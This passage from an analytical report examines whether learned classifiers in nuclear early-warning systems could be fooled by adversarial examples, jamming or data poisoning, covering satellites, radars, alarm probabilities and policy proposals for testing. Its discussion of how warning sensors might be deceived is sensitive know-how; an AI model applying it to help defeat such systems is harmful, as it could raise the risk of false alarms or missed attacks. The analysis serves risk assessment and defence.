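*da* / (*da* + *f*(1 − *a*)).

Suppose a hypothetical warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each day, or about one every 27 years on average. Real false alarms were more frequent than that in 1979 and 1980.

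| Chance of an attack that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% |

In the first row, a million days would include about one attack and 100 false alarms. The equipment is the same in every row, so the crew's confidence in a crisis would come almost entirely from what they already believed about the other side's intentions.

Suppose that, during the crisis in the last row, an opponent's triggering attacks raise the chance of a false alarm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 a day. The chance that an alarm is real then drops from 99 to 50 percent. The opponent may not have to carry out a triggering attack to have an effect, because a crew with good reason to think that someone could fake an alarm should trust a genuine one less.

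Masking, by contrast, makes the absence of an alarm less reassuring. If it cuts the detection rate from 99 to 50 percent in the same crisis, 98 percent of alarms are still real, but the chance that an attack is under way on a day without an alarm rises from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200.

### Who would want each error

A government planning a surprise strike has the most obvious reason to use a masking attack. Even partial success might be enough. If the satellites miss a launch and the radars detect it some minutes later, the other side's leaders lose those minutes of warning.

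A nuclear-armed state's motive for faking an attack by its own missiles is harder to see, because the victim might retaliate against it. A third party that wanted two rivals to fight would have a clearer motive, but it would have to imitate another country's missiles. Zhang and colleagues suggest a less dramatic purpose, which is to overwhelm human reviewers with false detections until they have to ignore the software. Such an attack could prepare the way for a real launch, but it would be conspicuous and give the defenders a chance to find the cause.

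In theatre warning, an army might fake launches to keep enemy soldiers in shelters, or hide the launch of a few missiles aimed at a particular base.

### What each error costs

The harm from a false alarm or a missed attack depends on how people respond. Let *F* be the harm from acting on a false alarm and *M* the harm from failing to act on a real one. Acting has the lower expected harm if the probability of a real attack is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). Phoning another command centre does almost no harm. If *F* is a thousandth of *M*, a probability of 0.1 percent is enough, so even the peacetime alarm in the table, with its 1 percent chance of being real, justifies a call. If acting means launching nuclear weapons, the probability has to exceed 50 percent when the two harms are equal, and 90 percent when a mistaken launch is nine times as bad as a missed attack.

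Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a false alarm (*F*) or a missed attack (*M*). *F* is arguably larger for a country with forces that would survive a first strike, such as submarines at sea, because it could still retaliate after a miss, whereas launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. For a country with a small and vulnerable force, *M* is larger because a missed attack could leave it unable to retaliate.

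That may help to explain a difference between Chinese and US writing. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI. Unlike US military analysts, the writers were mainly concerned with preventing misses. Richter and Tom connect this to China's long-standing effort to make a small nuclear force more likely to survive an attack, partly by reacting faster. A 2020 Chinese military textbook emphasises rapid response and hardly mentions false alarms. A research director in the missile force won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

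If Chinese engineers acted on this priority, they would presumably choose lower thresholds and looser rules for confirmation, which would make it harder to hide a launch but easier to trigger a false alarm. A US system that required agreement between sensors would make it easier to hide a launch and harder to trigger a false alarm. This is an inference from published priorities, and the 2018 analysis covered writing on AI in general, not the design of warning systems.

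Chinese experts have also warned about false alarms. In a 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper, one used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, argued that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers kept their nuclear forces at higher readiness.

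## What the experiments imply for satellites and warning radars

Whatever the attacker's goal, the altered signal has to reach the sensor. The physical attacks described so far worked at 60 metres or less, and the attackers usually had a copy of the model or could submit trial inputs to it. The laboratory results carry over very differently to infrared warning satellites, large ground radars and the imaging satellites that governments use to watch launch sites before a launch.

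### Infrared warning satellites

A satellite in geosynchronous orbit is about 36,000 kilometres above the launches it watches, some 800,000 times the longest distance used in the infrared tests. Most of the laboratory methods could not work at that distance. Stumpp, Byrne and George (2023), in *Point-Source Target Detection and Localization in Single-Frame Infrared Imagery*, explain that threats often appear to warning satellites as dim points against a complex background and a single pixel covers a large area. The shaped patches that hid pedestrians would therefore be useless.

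The satellite's optics spread a point over several pixels, in proportions set by the optics and the point's exact position, so an attacker controls only the point's brightness and path. In the earlier linear example, if the signs of the weights are random, an attacker who could set only one brightness for each of the 400 frames would shift the score by about 0.32 instead of 2.0.

Physics also limits how far an attacker can manipulate brightness and path, though this argument is inference and nobody has tested it on a warning classifier. A long-range missile has to burn a lot of propellant in a few minutes, so its builders can't dim the plume much without losing thrust and therefore range. To imitate a launch, a source would have to be bright enough to see from orbit and then climb and accelerate as a rocket does, so it would more or less have to be a rocket. But this assumes that the software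 checks for such motion. In 1983 the Soviet computer reported five missiles when its satellites detected sunlight on clouds, which doesn't climb.

New weapons also make it harder for a classifier to reject false plumes and paths on physical grounds, because it has to accept fainter plumes and less regular paths as real. GAO attributes the planned low-orbit network partly to rivals' work on hypersonic weapons, which current satellites cannot easily detect, identify or track. According to Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, the next geosynchronous satellites should detect "faster and dimmer missiles".

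The attacker would also have almost no feedback. The projected-light attack on traffic signs needed up to 65 percent fewer trial inputs than earlier methods, according to Zimmer and colleagues, but it still needed some. An outsider would not see the output of a warning satellite's classifier. A government with infrared satellites could watch its own test launches and learn how a changed plume looks from orbit, but not how the other side's software scored it. Each test would also give the other side a recording to study. In the real attack, the change would have to work from ignition until the engines stopped, with no chance to correct it.

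Secrecy may protect the model less than it seems to. Stumpp and colleagues retrained published networks, designed to find planes, ships and other small objects, on simulated satellite images. The retrained networks consistently found more than 80 percent of the targets with few false alarms. If the developers of a real system started from the same published designs, an opponent could build a substitute with a similar structure. Many people have the skills to do this. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* reviews more than 1,000 papers and reports that at least 70 percent of publications in the field come from Chinese laboratories.

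An attack might not transfer. The high transfer rates in earlier experiments came from images with thousands of pixels, and there seem to be no published figures for point sources. Overall, the evidence suggests that a subtle adversarial example would be difficult to use against an infrared warning satellite, more because of the physics than because of secrecy.

### Few real launches to learn from

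Training data are scarce. The US radio trials of 1966 and 1967 covered 210 Soviet tests of intercontinental missiles, a tiny number by machine-learning standards. Researchers without access to secret recordings have even less data. Stumpp and colleagues found no public recordings suitable for their task. One commonly used collection of real infrared images had only 427, with hand-drawn labels and mixed scenes and sensors. *MWIRSTD* (2024), a paper on an infrared dataset, notes that collecting more is hard because it would require flying several aircraft and missiles at the same time.

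Simulation is the usual remedy for a shortage of labelled data. The US Air Force thesis *Unresolved Object Detection Using Synthetic Data Generation and Artificial Neural Networks* (Sinn, 2019) calls the optimal use of neural networks for this task "intractable" because of the volume of labelled data needed to cover all the objects, backgrounds, weather and sensors. Sinn used an Air Force Institute of Technology simulator that has 182 settings for the scene and sensor and 13 for each moving object. Stumpp and colleagues used the same program to generate 700,000 frames from the viewpoint of geostationary orbit. They kept 420,000 after discarding frames with missing data or no target in view, then trained and tested the networks on 161,000 of these with relatively faint targets.

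Developers of operational systems are less short of data because they have secret recordings. Aviation Week's *Spacecom* report said that the US military had tracked more than 11,000 missile launches in the war in Ukraine. Most of these were presumably shorter-range missiles, which would make the recordings more useful for theatre warning than for strategic warning. Nobody has a recording of a large nuclear attack. A new sensor also starts with no recordings of its own. *Space Development Agency satellites poised to track first missile test* (Albon, 2024) reported that the agency's first tracking satellites were collecting data in April 2024, but that none had yet been in the right position during a missile launch.

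If this shortage leads developers to rely on simulated launches, it could help an attacker. An opponent can also write a simulator, and it knows its own missiles better than the defender does. Its substitute training data might therefore resemble the defender's more closely than one would expect of secret data. In RAND's small experiment with photographs, blurring the attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor hardly weakened the attack.

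Training on simulated data could also make a classifier easier to fool. In every frame of the collection that Stumpp and colleagues generated, the program inserted one target into a background. Lidar detectors trained with copied-in cars became more likely to accept false cars. A launch classifier trained on inserted plumes might develop the same weakness, though nobody has published a test of this. But simulation also lets developers produce as many unusual or hostile examples as they like, which they could use for adversarial training.

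### Large ground radars

A warning radar relies mainly on how an object moves. Once a missile's engines have stopped and it is above the atmosphere, it moves almost entirely under gravity, so its path is determined by its position and velocity at one moment, which take three numbers each. If a radar measures the distance and two angles at ten moments, it has 30 numbers, and a ballistic path must fit all of them with only six free parameters. That leaves 24 checks on whether the path is ballistic, although noise makes them approximate.

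Conventional software can make these checks without a learned classifier, so an adversarial example doesn't get around them. To create a false track, an attacker would have to forge echoes that stay physically accurate for several minutes, rather than exploit the quirks of a trained model. A masking attack might cause a classifier to label a missile as a piece of an old satellite, but a path that ends on a city would contradict the label.

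The checks are weaker during powered flight and for weapons that manoeuvre. *Space Target Classification Improvement by Generating Micro-Doppler Signatures Considering Incident Angle* mentions that a radar may get only 10 to 20 measurements during powered flight, which makes the target hard to detect and classify.

Learned classifiers have a more natural use later in the flight, in missile defence. *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* describes how one radar starts tracking the objects that a missile releases, and other radars then try to find the warhead among them. Warheads and decoys spin and wobble steadily, whereas debris tends to tumble. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported that the Pentagon was seeking AI to "cut through the confusion of missile defense". The missile's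 owner controls much of the input to these classifiers. A mistake at this stage could waste an interceptor or let a warhead through, but it would not normally create a false warning of attack.

An attacker could instead transmit its own signal. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, studied such signals at China's National University of Defense Technology. They report that existing attacks lose much of their effect when used against a different type of network, or when ordinary timing errors, phase shifts and noise distort the signal. Their own method, tested on nine networks in 72 pairings of source and target, beat the best earlier method by about 10 percent on average. They also report that their signals kept working under simulated distortion.

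The study's results come entirely from simulation, and its networks had to identify types of jamming, not missiles. The black-box attacker also had generous advantages, including knowledge of the radar's data format and equipment as good as the radar's own. A real opponent can record a warning radar's transmissions, which it can't do with an infrared sensor that only receives, but it still wouldn't see how the radar's software responded. Since the radar can follow a missile for many minutes, a deception that worked only briefly would leave a suspicious gap or a partial track.

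### Imaging satellites over launch sites

Laboratory results carry over best to satellites that photograph launch sites or image them by radar. Resolution matters more than distance here. In an image with 30-centimetre pixels, a 20-metre vehicle spans about 67 pixels, enough to show its shape and surface. Its owner controls the vehicle and the ground around it, and may have weeks to prepare.

The owner can also find out how the site looks from above, because commercial radar satellites are now common. Lemeire and colleagues report that two companies, Capella Space and ICEYE, were operating 55 between them in June 2025. Training data are also less of an obstacle. For *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024), researchers simulated radar images of the MSTAR vehicles from three-dimensional models found on the internet. The models didn't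 match the real vehicles exactly, but a developer and an opponent could start from the same public material.

Several obstacles remain for an attacker. The outdoor patches lost their effect as the drone climbed, and Zhang and colleagues at RAND compare their flights at 120 metres with a realistic distance of 250 kilometres. A better lens can make up for distance, but the attacker doesn't choose the lens, the angle or the time of day. With more satellites, the same disguise has to work from more angles. All published attacks on radar images are still simulations.

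Imaging satellites are the easiest of the three sensors to fool, but a single error about their images probably does the least immediate damage. These satellites can show that mobile launchers have left their base, but they don't report missiles in flight. Analysts often have hours or days to request another image or check the first against other intelligence. A successful attack could still hide preparations or suggest ones that weren't happening, and either could affect how leaders interpreted a later alarm.

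### Where a satellite's data could be altered

An attacker who can't produce the right signal from outside might try to interfere with the satellite's data or its model. Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, surveyed these possibilities for spacecraft in general and found very little earlier research. The main ones differ in the access they require:

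| What the attacker alters | Access needed | Adversarial example? |
|---|---|---|
| The scene in front of the sensor | None to the spacecraft | Yes, physical |
| The data between the sensor and the classifier | Software on board | Yes, digital |
| The stored model | Command link or ground computers | No, the input is unchanged |
| The training data | The developer's or a supplier's computers | No, this is data poisoning |

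The researchers simulated two attacks using NASA's open-source flight software. In one, they changed a setting that controls how strongly a navigation model adjusts to each error during training, then retrained the model. Its errors became enormous, but they were also enormous in the baseline test when the same setting was high, so the result mainly confirms that someone who can retrain a model can ruin it.

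In the other simulation, a program added noise to video frames from the landing of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars before the frames reached a network that recognises craters. The network stopped recognising them. The noise was random rather than calculated to fool the network, so the experiment tests the effect of poor image quality more than that of adversarial examples. It also doesn't show that anyone could cause this failure through the camera, because the program was already inside the flight software.

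Thummala and colleagues doubt that an intruder with command access would bother with subtle inputs, because corrupting or deleting the model is quicker and more powerful. They worry more about transfer, where an attack on one spacecraft also works on another. Custom software used to make this unlikely, but developers now share more datasets and flight software. They add that limited onboard computing power may force designers to use simpler models, which could be less robust and are hard to update in orbit.

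How far the experiments apply to warning satellites is uncertain, since the satellites' builders have good reason not to share data or models. But satellites in a large network may well run the same model. An input that fooled one might then fool others watching the same event, so adding satellites would help less than one would expect from their number.

### Jamming, decoys and intrusion

The strongest practical objection to all this is that an attacker has simpler options. Zhang and colleagues make this argument most clearly, in the case of imaging radar. They see no operational sense in an attack that fools only the software, because a transmitter that can add noise or false objects to a radar image may deceive people too. They conclude that, apart from digital attacks, learned target recognition doesn't appear to give an opponent a new weakness worth exploiting in these radars. They also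 point out that an intruder who can edit sensor data could do something more destructive.

The simpler methods have their own requirements. According to the same report, deceiving an imaging radar with a transmitter requires tracking the radar very accurately. Decoys have to resemble the real thing, and intruders have to get into a well-guarded network. Still, these methods would all be threats even if the warning system contained no machine learning. Judging the risk a classifier adds therefore means identifying attacks that would succeed against it but fail against conventional software and an alert crew.

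Lemeire and colleagues argue that adversarial attacks appeal to an attacker because they are stealthy and less likely to escalate into physical conflict than attacks with missiles or lasers. RAND's audio test supports the claim about stealth. Static and a lower sampling rate did more damage than the adversarial attack but left clear statistical traces. The adversarial recordings were much harder to tell from ordinary ones.

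Suppose, using invented numbers, that jamming or a decoy would work half the time and that an adversarial example would independently work 10 percent of the time. Having both options raises the attacker's chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, so the classifier adds little risk. Now suppose that the attacker also has to go unnoticed, and that jamming or a decoy succeeds unnoticed only 5 percent of the time. If the adversarial example still does so 10 percent of the time, the combined chance is 14.5 percent, nearly three times as high as without the classifier.

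Secrecy matters most to someone hiding a launch, because jamming may alert the crew, whereas a track silently discarded by the software would not. The objection is therefore weakest where a learned filter removes events before anyone sees them. It is stronger for false alarms, because a fake launch consistent with a second sensor's data would probably deceive conventional software too.

An attacker may be able to combine jamming with adversarial examples. Xing and colleagues designed jamming signals with a small addition meant to stop a network from recognising the type of jamming. A classifier that detects interference is therefore useful to a defender but also gives an attacker another possible target.

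Defenders can retrain a model once they notice an attack. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the contest over radar in the Second World War, when the side that recognised and countered a new technique faster gained the advantage. They estimate that software patches and other countermeasures take days to weeks to develop. That is fast enough to protect a system against an opponent who rehearses openly or repeats an attack, but too slow to help during a missile's flight.

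## What analysts conclude about learned classifiers in nuclear warning

Commissions, research institutes and individual scholars disagree about whether AI belongs in nuclear warning. They offer judgement rather than experimental evidence, and none reports having tested a warning classifier. Some have worked with people who run real warning systems, but secrecy limits what they can cite, so readers have to judge their conclusions by the reasons they give in public.

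### The case for using AI

The best-known recommendation comes from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that advised the president and Congress. In 2021 it recommended, in a footnote, that AI help with early warning, launch detection and sensor fusion "to validate single sensor detections and potentially eliminate false detections" (quoted in Tamburrini, 2023, *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*). The commission also insisted that only people should authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

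Austin Long, a nuclear policy specialist at MIT who used to work for the US Joint Staff, makes a fuller argument in a background essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). He points out that software already does much of the processing of infrared and radar data. He says AI could compare new detections with recordings of past launches and quickly add intelligence about an opponent's nuclear readiness. Long accepts that AI could raise a false alarm but considers the risk "likely modest" compared with that of the present system. He gives no false-alarm rate for either and doesn't discuss inputs that an opponent has altered.

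Adding intelligence reports to the score could also mislead the crew, who might count the same reports twice. In the earlier example, an alarm was about 50 percent likely to be real on a day with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack. If reports of unusual activity at enemy bases multiplied the odds of an attack by ten, the alarm would be about 91 percent likely to be real. If the software had already counted those reports and the crew allowed for them again, the crew would put the likelihood at about 99 percent.

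Other supporters also emphasise false alarms, including two cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department. Cox and Williams argued in 2021 that AI could prevent false positives and close calls. Sankaran proposed in 2019 a system that would generate arguments against the belief that an attack was under way when everyone feared that it was. Such a system might have helped in 1983, but it would also be an attractive target for a masking attack, since its purpose is to find innocent explanations.

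Chinese experts are divided over AI in nuclear warning and command. Some, including Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun in a 2022 article cited by Richter and Tom, expect AI to tell real alarms from false ones, but Richter and Tom cite no error rates to support this. A European Leadership Network bibliography of Chinese writing (2023) describes both hopes for faster and more accurate warning and fears that AI could be destabilising. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, warned in April 2025 that AI in nuclear command systems would raise the risk of escalation. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) lists radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese systems that already use AI.

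### The case against

Tamburrini, of the University of Naples, disputes the US commission's advice. His argument has several steps:

- A classifier needs many examples of launches, and these are scarce.
- Even a well-trained classifier sometimes makes mistakes. In nuclear warning a single mistake could be catastrophic, so people have to check its answers.
- Checking takes time, which may cancel out the time that automation was supposed to save.
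- Checking is also difficult, because a neural network may rely on features that mean nothing to a person, and because people tend to trust machines too much.

Tamburrini then discusses adversarial examples. Researchers have made classifiers mistake school buses for ostriches and three-dimensional models of turtles for rifles. Others projected light onto a stop sign so that a classifier labeled it a 30-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. Tamburrini concludes that "one cannot exclude" similar errors in nuclear warning, whether by accident or through a deliberate attack. He calls for a thorough assessment before anyone follows the commission's advice, but not for a ban.

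Crews already check alarms, which weakens the argument about time. In June 1980, NORAD took about three minutes to report that no sensor had detected anything, long before anyone knew why the displays were wrong. A crew could also compare a classifier's alarm with the raw data and radar data without understanding how the classifier works. This would be hardest in the first minutes of a flight, before the missile comes within range of a radar. It wouldn't help if the classifier had discarded a launch, because there would be no alarm to check.

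Tamburrini also writes that no patch exists for altered inputs. Adversarial training can greatly reduce the number of errors, though no method eliminates them.

McDonnell and colleagues add that people checking an AI system may, after using it for a long time, stop noticing its failures unless they are obvious. Too little trust is also dangerous, because a crew might dismiss a correct warning. The study quotes Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who promoted AI throughout the military as head of the Pentagon's AI centre but said there was "one area where I pause", nuclear command and control. His caution carries some weight because he had good reason to favour the technology, but the quotation doesn't give his reasons for pausing.

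### What policy papers say about manipulation

Several policy papers consider deliberate manipulation, though usually in a sentence or two. Besides the CNA study, they include *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, SIPRI, 2025), and the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*.

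| Paper | Based on | Manipulation discussed | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonnell and colleagues | Published research and two expert workshops | Altered training data | Leaders escalate because of a false warning |
| Su and colleagues | Official documents and scholarly writing | Corrupted training data, perhaps through a cyber operation | Flawed or dangerous decisions |
| SIPRI, June 2025 | Published research | Attacks on the integrity of a model | Critical errors in judging threats |
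| Federation of American Scientists, memo | Public statements and a US government guide to AI risk | Poisoned data, altered code and adversarial examples | Distorted analysis of warning data |

Only the memo mentions adversarial examples by name. The first two papers are mainly about data poisoning, so they say little about whether someone could fool a finished classifier from outside.

The four papers agree that manipulation is a risk, but their findings are not independent. Chernavskikh and Palayer, for example, take their point about integrity from two earlier policy reports. Both SIPRI papers and Tamburrini also draw a lesson from the Soviet alarm of 1983. Tamburrini credits Petrov with saving humanity from nuclear war, while Chernavskikh and Palayer write that he chose not to report the alarm. Podvig's account contradicts both versions.

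Launch-on-warning is the option of firing missiles before the other side's warheads land. Su and colleagues write that a false alarm is most dangerous for a country with this option, because its leaders may have to decide before they can be sure an attack is real. But the researchers also state that nobody has yet directly linked AI to the warning systems that countries are building for launch-on-warning.

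*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that political leaders will never hand the launch decision to a machine, partly because AI is still too easy to manipulate through its inputs. It argues that the greater danger comes from arms races, misjudgement and fast, manoeuvring missiles that leave less time to decide. This may be right about launch decisions, but a president who keeps full control of the decision can still base it on a false alarm. According to the policy memo, early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI.

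### Judging the risk task by task

The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report summarises a one-day meeting held that February, which brought together more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and other organisations. Participants thought it unhelpful to be simply for or against AI in nuclear systems. They sorted its possible uses into eight groups, from weapons research and maintenance to the direction of nuclear forces. The risk depends on the task, the particular system and the role people keep.

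The participants seem to have been more worried about early warning than Long was. They noted that using AI to combine data from warning sites could increase the risk of an accidental error, although better analysis of intelligence might reduce other risks. The report doesn't give the number of participants who held this view. Its policy options are the federation's, and individual participants did not necessarily endorse them.

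This approach fits the technical evidence better than a general verdict on AI, but its categories are too broad. "Situation monitoring", for instance, covers both intelligence gathering and launch detection. Even within launch detection, a classifier that labels an event on the operator's screen is much less dangerous than one that removes the event. The federation also warns that a tool brought in for a minor task may gradually take on a more sensitive one, and recommends a new review and tests before that happens.

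### Road signs and secret sensors

Tamburrini's examples show that learned classifiers can make mistakes that a person would not. They don't show how likely such mistakes are in a warning system, because an attacker has far less to alter on a distant missile than on a road sign. The digital attack on an infrared target detector would have been a better example, though its targets were also much larger than a point source.

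The comparison with human vision doesn't apply well to missile warning either. Anyone can see that a school bus is not an ostrich, but it takes training and other data to tell a faint plume from sunlight on a cloud. A person is therefore less likely to correct the classifier's mistakes in missile warning than in the familiar experiments. This strengthens Tamburrini's case for caution, but for a different reason from the one he gives.

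To show that AI adds little risk, supporters such as Long would need to compare the false-alarm rates of the old and new systems under the same conditions, but both rates are secret. The US warning instruction that the Nautilus Institute obtained is partly redacted. Tamburrini quotes the researcher John Borrie, who wrote in 2019 that without declassified information it is "difficult to assess the pros and cons" of AI in these systems.

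According to the public record, two of the four alarms that led to threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 came from misjudged sensor data. A better classifier might have prevented those two, or about 1.3 a year. If all false alarms did equal harm, attackers would have to trigger more than 1.3 a year to outweigh that benefit. But an attacker can choose to act during a crisis, when a crew is most likely to believe an alarm, so one deliberate false alarm could do more harm than many accidental ones. A drop in the number of false alarms is therefore not enough to show that a classifier makes the system safer.

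### Who should have to prove their case

With so little evidence, the conclusion depends largely on which side bears the burden of proof. Critics can argue that anyone who wants to add a learned classifier should first show that it is safe, because a single error could contribute to a nuclear war and nobody could correct it afterwards.

Supporters can reply that keeping the existing system is also risky, because it makes errors too. Its software and crews would also fail a requirement to rule out every catastrophic mistake, and older software may miss the fainter plumes of new weapons. Critics can answer that engineers have studied the old system's errors for decades, while a new classifier could have unknown weaknesses that an opponent finds first. Supporters can respond that decoys and jamming may fool conventional software too, so the classifier should be judged by how much risk it adds.

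Ordinary testing can settle part of this dispute, but it takes a lot of data. If a classifier makes no errors in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it raises false alarms on fewer than one in 100,000 harmless events, they would need 300,000 such events without an error, which would take more than eight years at the earlier example's rate of 3,000 events a month. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 percent of launches would require 300 launches without a miss, more than the total number of Soviet tests in the US radio trials of the 1960s. Replaying old recordings would be faster, but the results would be valid only if the developers had not used those recordings for training.

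Even a perfect result would provide almost no evidence about how the classifier handles attacks, because the calculation assumes that future events resemble the tested ones, and an attacker looks for inputs that don't. The closest substitute is to have people who know exactly how the classifier works try repeatedly and seriously to fool it. If every attempt fails, that is encouraging but doesn't prove the classifier is secure, since someone else might succeed.

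On balance, the burden of proving a classifier safe should fall mainly on those who want to use it. Only the military and its contractors have the recordings, models and error rates, so an outside critic can't prove that a secret system is unsafe. The burden should be heaviest for a classifier that can discard an event or raise an alarm without separate confirmation, and lighter for one that only adds a label. The existing software should be tested the same way, or nobody will know whether the new classifier is an improvement.

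### Proposals for testing

The Federation of American Scientists' report recommends a special testing programme for AI in nuclear systems. For each use, evaluators would test reliability, false alarms, cybersecurity, resistance to manipulation, and whether performance changes over time. They would also test the operators and the AI together under realistic conditions. The federation expects the standard to be much higher than for ordinary software and doubts that general methods of certifying AI will be enough.

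The memo proposes testing with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulating a range of known attacks on the AI and its users. Five parts of the US government, including Strategic Command and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, would write the rules for the tests. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply them. This would give the testers access to secret data and operational experience, but Strategic Command, the main user of the warnings, would also help judge the AI.

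Carlini and Wagner found that a defence can stop known attacks and still fail against one adapted to it, so evaluators would have to test each new defence with attacks adapted to it. They would also have to repeat the work whenever developers retrained the model or connected it to a new sensor.

Su and colleagues want governments to agree on principles for safety and reliability testing, backed by technical standards and oversight. Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest training operators to compare several sources and to question an AI system's recommendations. Neither paper explains how one country could verify another's tests. Publishing the full results would be risky because an opponent could use the inputs that fooled a classifier to start designing an attack.
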